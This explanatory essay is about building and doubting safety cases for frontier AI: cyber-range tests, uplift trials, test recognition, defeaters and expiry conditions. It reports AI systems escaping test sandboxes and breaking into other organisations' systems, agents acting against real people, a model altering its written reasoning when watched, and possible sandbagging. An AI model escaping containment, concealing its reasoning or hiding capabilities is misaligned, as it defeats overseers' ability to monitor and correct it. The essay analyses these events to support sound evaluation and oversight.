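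On AISI's hardened cyber range, AI models had to gain control of a simulated research department's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The simulation had no human defenders, and one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

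These caveats limit what the successes show, but they don't give a developer an inability argument. To argue that GPT-6.2 Astra can't break into a defended company, OpenAI would need evidence that human defenders would have stopped it, and AISI's test provides none. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools or a human guide might have improved them. The developer of such a model would have to argue mainly from its safeguards.

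AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is the question in M's safety case. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't settle that question for Sol either, because they show only that Sol didn't solve this simulation with these tools. A claim about Sol's limits would need its own version of P3.

Safer test conditions can make P3 harder to defend. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AISI gave AI agents internet access to match an attacker's tools, and some agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access. These changes were surely right, but an attacker's copy of a model won't have those controls, so a low score under them is weaker evidence of what the model could do for an attacker.

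### A trial with 153 novices

Tests of models working alone can't show how much they help people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured this directly, though for laboratory work, not hacking. They randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little laboratory experience access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

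Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The premise that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory remains contested after this result, although a developer might cite it as supporting evidence.

The trial was too small for such rare successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

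Whether the result settles the premise depends on how the premise is worded. A rough calculation from the same counts puts the effect of AI on the success rate between a drop of 10 percentage points and a rise of 7. The trial therefore supports the premise "AI adds less than 10 points", as in P1. It leaves open the premise "AI doesn't double a novice's chances", because when success is rare, a small change in points can be a large change in proportion.

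Other measurements in the trial tended to favour the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a model that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is better treated as a reason to run a larger trial than as a finding.

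The trial also has its own version of P3. Participants had four hours of training in AI use, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image to them. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models, although heavier use didn't predict success in the cell culture task. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk, or of the effect of models with better tools. The models tested are also more than a year old.

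By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two findings are consistent if AI helps people answer questions much more than it helps them handle cells. Hacking happens on a computer, so M's reviewer may find the second study more relevant, but neither study measures how much M helps.

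### The experimenter's regress

A model can get a low score because it is weak or because the test was poor. The sociologist Harry Collins found the same problem in physics, where he had followed the search for gravitational waves since 1972. In the early years, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected the waves, and six other experiments found nothing. Collins (2018) explains in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that repeating an experiment can't settle such a dispute alone. Experiments take skill, and the only reliable sign that somebody has done one properly is that it gives the right result. If people disagree about the right result, they will also disagree about which experiments were good. Collins calls this the *experimenter's regress*.

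P3 fits the pattern closely. Testers are good if they bring out everything M can do, but nobody can tell whether they have without already knowing what M can do. When M's scores level off, the developer concludes that the testers have reached M's limit, while a reviewer who suspects M can do more concludes that they have run out of ideas.

The regress affects low scores much more than high ones. When GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the simulated network, nobody had to ask whether AISI's testers were skilled enough to reveal the ability. The router might still have made the task too easy, but the testers could check that by fixing the router and running the test again.

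The best-known reply to Collins is *calibration*, or checking an instrument on a case where the answer is already known. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Allan Franklin points out that Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them, while Weber's analysis method missed such pulses. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and searched their own data for the waves using Weber's preferred method. Franklin concludes that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim.

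Collins answers that Weber could have held out longer by denying that the pulses were a fair substitute for gravitational waves. Franklin accepts that the case is unusual, because the substitute signal is much less open to dispute in most physics experiments. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, adds that calibration and measurement can depend on each other without trapping physicists in the regress.

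Collins's argument shows that a determined critic can always keep a dispute going, but not that the critic's doubts are always equally reasonable. A board that has to choose a probability for P3 can give substantial weight to a successful calibration even if somebody still objects.

### Models that recognise tests

AI testers have a difficulty that the physicists didn't, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses of AI, and asked whether each was a test. They scored the models by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real use about 89% of the time. The lowest score was 0.76. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google,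 each company's newest model in the study did best. The study didn't include the GPT-6 models, but the trend suggests that they recognise tests at least as well.

Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model could understate another's ability, in some cases by up to 0.08. They treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't spot a test when asked probably won't spot one unprompted. But this depends on another premise that nobody has tested, that the models answer honestly, and a model that hides its skill at hacking might also hide its skill at recognising tests.

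Recognising a test makes P3 false only if M also does worse because of it. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It cites another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a search of their written reasoning may miss this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies six openly available models and concludes that no single measure captures the ability to recognise tests.

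Most of this research is about whether models behave well, but M's safety case is about what M can do. Fine-tuning M on solved tasks gives some protection, because a model should find it harder to hold back when training rewards success. Goemans and colleagues list this as evidence against sandbagging, but warn that it can fail if the solved examples are poor. The problem is already serious enough to stop some assessments of models' behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

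### Planting an ability for testers to find

Calibration can help with AI tests too. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity during a test until it behaved as it did with real users. Because they had created the difference, they knew what result to expect if the method worked.

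M's developer could do something similar for P3. Gravitational-wave researchers used to practise on data in which a few colleagues had secretly inserted fake signals. An outside group could likewise train a hidden hacking ability into some copies of a model, mix them with ordinary copies, and give them all to the testers without saying which were which. If the testers found the ability in 18 of 20 altered copies and raised no false alarms, their miss rate would be 10%, rather than the 30% the reviewer had assumed. With the same starting probability of 0.70, a clean result from one team would then raise the probability of P3 to 0.63 ÷ (0.63 + 0.03), or about 0.955, which is above the board's threshold.

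Twenty copies give only a rough estimate, and Collins's objection still applies. An ability planted last week may be easier to find than one M acquired in ordinary training. The reviewer should say what makes the planted ability easier to find, so that the outside group can plant a harder one and try again. If the group can't plant one she finds realistic, she has reason to keep her figure of 30%. P3 then stays at 0.875, and the board should hold M back or ask for an argument that doesn't depend on P3.

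## When a settled premise is doubted again

Suppose the board accepts P3 (that the tests show the most M can do), releases M, and a month later learns of a defeater, a reason to doubt P3. How much of the safety case the developer has to redo depends on whether the defeater suggests that P3 is false or only weakens the evidence for it.

### Rebutting P3 and undercutting it

In the philosopher John Pollock's terms, a *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. Suppose a wall looks red. If the person who painted it says it is white, her word rebuts the claim that it is red. A red lamp shining on the wall only undercuts the claim, because the wall would look red under that lamp whatever its colour.

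A second team would rebut P3 if it raised M's help to 12 points with tools that existed at the time of the tests. P3 would be undercut if an engineer discovered that M's connection to its hacking tools had failed for the last two of the six weeks of testing. The developer had argued that the testers reached M's limit, on the grounds that the scores stopped rising in those two weeks. But with the connection down, the scores would have stopped rising even if the testers had not reached M's limit.

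In the earlier illustration, the reviewer gave P3 a probability of 0.70, and a score of 10 points or more from a second team cut it to 0.25. The failed connection cuts it only to 0.61. The earlier figures made the scores 1.5 times as likely to level off if P3 was true as if it was false (90% against 60%), so without that evidence the odds on P3 fall to 0.70 ÷ 0.30 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.56 to 1.

The developer can repair the failed connection and run the last two weeks again. The second team's result is harder to answer, because the developer has to give up P3 unless it finds a mistake in that team's work. In SACM, an author could mark P3 itself "defeated" after the second team's result, but after the failed connection could mark only the link between P3 and the scores that way.

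### How a doubt moves through the argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) set out what should happen once somebody raises a doubt. They applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues.

1. The team that writes the safety case searches it for defeaters. Colleagues who didn't work on it search next, and then outsiders do. The team revises the safety case after each search.
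2. Somebody investigates each defeater. An *exact* defeater directly denies a claim, while an *exploratory* one raises a doubt that needs looking into.
3. If the investigation bears out an exact defeater, the claim becomes "false". If it bears out an exploratory one, the claim becomes "unsupported".
4. Every claim above an unsupported claim becomes unsupported too, including the top one.
5. The developer removes the doubt by changing the system or the argument. If only a minor doubt is left, the author may record it as a *residual doubt*, and somebody has to assess the risk and accept it.

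A claim also stays unsupported if the investigation is inconclusive. If nobody can find out whether novices have a tool that M's testers lacked, neither P3 nor the conclusion that M is safe enough to release has support. That seems the right default for P3, since the developer is in the best position to investigate.

Barrett and colleagues want separate challengers because people who write a safety case for their own product are trying to reach a particular answer. In one example they give, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. They compare the two sides to a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, whose opposite biases should at least partly cancel out. But this doesn't correct for biases that both sides share.

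The method prioritizes doubts by how likely each is to prove correct, how much it would harm the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. Barrett and colleagues estimated the likelihoods with a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert such as an economist. The panel's estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the eight doubts in the template, and 19% for the eighth, that a model might scheme its way past fine-tuning. Repeating the exercise ten times gave similar answers, but that is mainly evidence of consistency rather than accuracy. The panel's good performance on 100 general forecasting questions is more encouraging, though none of those questions was about a safety case.

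The residual doubts fall into four categories. The examples from M's safety case are invented.

| Category | What is in doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether a step of reasoning is complete | The list may omit a kind of attack that nobody has thought of |
| Evidential | Small weaknesses that several pieces of evidence share | The same graders scored every test and may have repeated a small mistake |
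| Interior | Whether a logically valid step is sound in this setting | M's average help is below the margin, but attackers can choose the tasks where it helps most |
| Contextual | Conditions outside the developer's control | Hacking tools may improve faster than expected |

Barrett and colleagues added the contextual category to Bloomfield and Rushby's three, and they call their analysis preliminary. The category is useful for M because most of the doubt about P5 (that nobody will get more capability out of M after release) comes from outside the company. But categorizing that doubt doesn't make it acceptable, because only minor doubts may remain in the safety case and this one isn't minor.

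Somebody also has to be able to estimate the risk. The template relies on monitoring to detect any novel kind of attack within a day, so that the developer can take the model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues suppose that monitoring would eventually detect such an attack, but sometimes too late. To accept that doubt, somebody has to judge how much damage the attack would do in the meantime, and nobody can describe a novel attack in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which presumably means arguing that the victims could absorb the damage and recover.

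### Recording why a doubt was dismissed

A developer will dismiss some doubts, and people who review the safety case later need to know why. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found no agreed standard for recording such doubts, known as defeaters. It proposes recording each one on a form called a Defeater Card.

An author who dismisses a defeater has to record the reason and the assumptions behind it. The card also has space for the defeater's status, any remaining risk, and disagreements among the reviewers. Gohar and colleagues want authors to keep the challenges and replies as well, because a rejected argument can be as informative as an accepted one. They also ask what should prompt someone to re-examine doubts that are unresolved or still changing.

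M's developer might fill in part of a card like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The testers never gave M a popular network scanner |
| Source | An outside reviewer compared the testers' tools with those on hacking forums |
| Reason for dismissing it | In a two-day trial, the scanner raised M's score on none of the tasks |
| Assumptions | Two days is long enough to learn the scanner, and the scanner won't change much |
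| Remaining risk | A later version might help M more |
| Look again when | The makers release a new version |

The assumptions are probably the most useful entry, because they let a reviewer who learns that most novices practise for a month see at once that the two-day trial proves little. Without them, the file would show only that somebody had raised a concern about the scanner and somebody else had addressed it.

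Gohar and colleagues fill in a card for a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety case assumed that the sensors would back each other up. The card records that when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can make their shared errors worse.

A developer using cards can still record a dozen trivial doubts and leave out the serious one, a practice Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". They also complain that some published defeaters amount to "unless it doesn't work", which leaves nothing to investigate. They have tried the cards on two detailed examples and published twelve more, but haven't yet studied how other teams would use the cards.

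### When an author may stop looking

People can raise doubts forever, so authors need a rule for when to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby require the argument to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. In the earlier bridge example, the steel could take more than twice the expected stress, so learning that lorries will be 10% heavier wouldn't be a reason to close the bridge.

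That rule suits bridges because engineers have already seen most of the ways bridges fail. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that a list of worrying scenarios can't be complete for frontier AI, because some outcomes will be ones nobody could have expected. If MIRI is right, an author who claims that an AI safety case is indefeasible is probably overconfident.

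The events of 2026 support MIRI's view. Developers test dangerous abilities in *sandboxes*, closed computing environments meant to keep a model away from live systems. Before the summer of 2026, a safety case might reasonably have assumed this isolation without arguing for it. That summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments, and some broke into other organisations' systems, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. These escapes contradicted the premise that the tests were isolated.

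In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had strengthened its isolation, restricted network access and reviewed individual workloads before letting them restart. OpenAI kept many workloads for its new Astra models paused until they met the stricter requirements. On 20 September, a mistake in the settings for looking up internet addresses nevertheless gave a model in training limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

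The isolation premise was in doubt again within weeks of the August repairs, so it would have been a mistake to call it indefeasible. In November, OpenAI said that the July break-in had shown why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now relies on several layers of protection, so its argument needs only the weaker premise that they won't all fail together. That premise still needs support, because a model that can find a hole in the network settings may also be able to find one in the monitoring system.

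Another premise came into doubt in September. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour. This check works only if the written reasoning is a stable guide to what the model does. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of how well the model could evade oversight. Astra began to recognise when it was being watched and changed its explanations to suit the study.

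This doubt undercuts the evidence that Astra behaves well, but it isn't evidence that Astra behaves badly. In one of OpenAI's tests of computer use, 3.4% of Astra's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 18.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If those results are sound, Astra behaves better than the older model, even though a reviewer can learn less from its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so the old premise may still hold for those tasks.

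Some doubts about written reasoning have held up less well. While training some recent models, OpenAI accidentally let the AI graders that decide a model's reward see its reasoning, which could teach a model to write whatever the graders like. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake hadn't made the reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood's agreement is more useful because it is a separate organisation, although it discussed the review with OpenAI staff.

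Developers can't promise that surprises will stop, but they can ask the board to approve a model for a shorter period. Suppose that, for models like M, information that would change the decision to release turns up once every 20 months on average. If it arrives at random, the chance that none will turn up is about 95% for the next month (e^(−1/20)) and about 55% for the next year (e^(−12/20)). A board that wants 95% confidence that its decision will hold for the whole period could approve M for a month but not for a year.

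### An expiry condition for P5

As written, P5 covers the whole future. An expiry condition would limit it to a fixed period and specify what would end that period early.

The length of the period depends on how fast users might improve M. In the earlier example, users raised the help another company's model gave from 6 points to 13 in four months, or 1.75 points a month. M starts at 7 points, so at that rate it would reach the 10-point margin in about seven weeks. If M were retested every three months, as planned, it would be on sale above the margin for more than a month before anybody noticed. Monthly retests would be frequent enough if P5 expired at 8.25 points, because one more month at the same rate would bring M to 10.

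The developer could therefore write that P5 expires as soon as one of these things happens:

- A month passes without a retest using the newest tools.
- A retest puts M's help at 8.25 points or more.
- Somebody publishes a way to make M complete a listed task that it failed in the tests.
- The developer lets customers fine-tune M.
- Somebody steals M's weights.

When P5 expires, the developer stops M from helping with hacking until the board has approved a new argument.

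Even with 1,200 novices in each group, chance alone can shift the retest's result by about 3 points either way, so the developer couldn't reliably detect a rise from 7 points to 8.25. It also couldn't recruit 2,400 novices every month. It could more easily have M attempt the tasks alone with the new tools each month, and repeat the full trial only if M's scores rose. The safety case would then need an argument for one more premise, that M can't become more helpful to novices without also doing better alone.

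Some surprises won't match anything on the list, so the developer also has to watch how people use M. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees tried a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. Watching the model in use had in effect reopened the premise that the original tests covered what mattered.

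An expiry condition is useful only if the developer can and will act on it. If thieves have M's weights, switching off the developer's copy doesn't affect theirs. A company that earns money from M also has a reason to keep it on sale, one of the doubts that Barrett and colleagues' panel rated, at 67%. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can halt output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, but somebody still has to give the instruction. It would be safer for the restriction on M to take effect automatically, so that the board has to decide to lift it.

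### What OpenAI wants argued before training

OpenAI's September proposal on training would require developers to argue for premises of this kind. The Indian Express describes three parts.

- *Alignment training.* The developer cleans up faulty training tasks and avoids rewarding models for exploiting them. It tracks whether models recognise tests and sets a level at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders can't see the models' written reasoning.
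- *Containment.* The developer attacks its own sandboxes using versions of the model in training, and closes any gaps it finds. It also stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring.* The developer watches for misaligned actions as they happen, and the run pauses automatically if an urgent alert goes unanswered.

Under this proposal, a developer would need evidence for both of the premises that came into doubt in 2026, isolation and readable reasoning. Once unalterable records are standard, a developer without them can hardly ask a reviewer to trust its logs.

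*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would review a safety case. Another staff member looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI also prepares a plan to pause every affected run immediately if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument.

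That plan works as an expiry condition for the whole safety case. The dissent report serves much the same purpose as Barrett and colleagues' internal challengers, but its author depends on the company for a job. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three former safety researchers alleged in October that OpenAI had fired them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers also warned that the firings were discouraging their former colleagues. If they were, a dissent report that raises no objections is weaker evidence that the argument has no flaws, whoever is right about the reason for the firings.

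OpenAI and the researchers did agree about written reasoning. In their letter, the researchers urged the company to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's reply that this needs an industry-wide commitment.

Responses to the September proposal have been cautiously favourable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure it would be enough but thought that carrying it out in full would be far better than current practice. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards, which it described as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that people could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert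 its developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would have less access than employees, when OpenAI's chief executive had promised them the same access in September.

On 1 December, OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed that companies should have to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the requirement. For the first such level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model, so this would become the main premise for a developer to defend.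 OpenAI itself has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.
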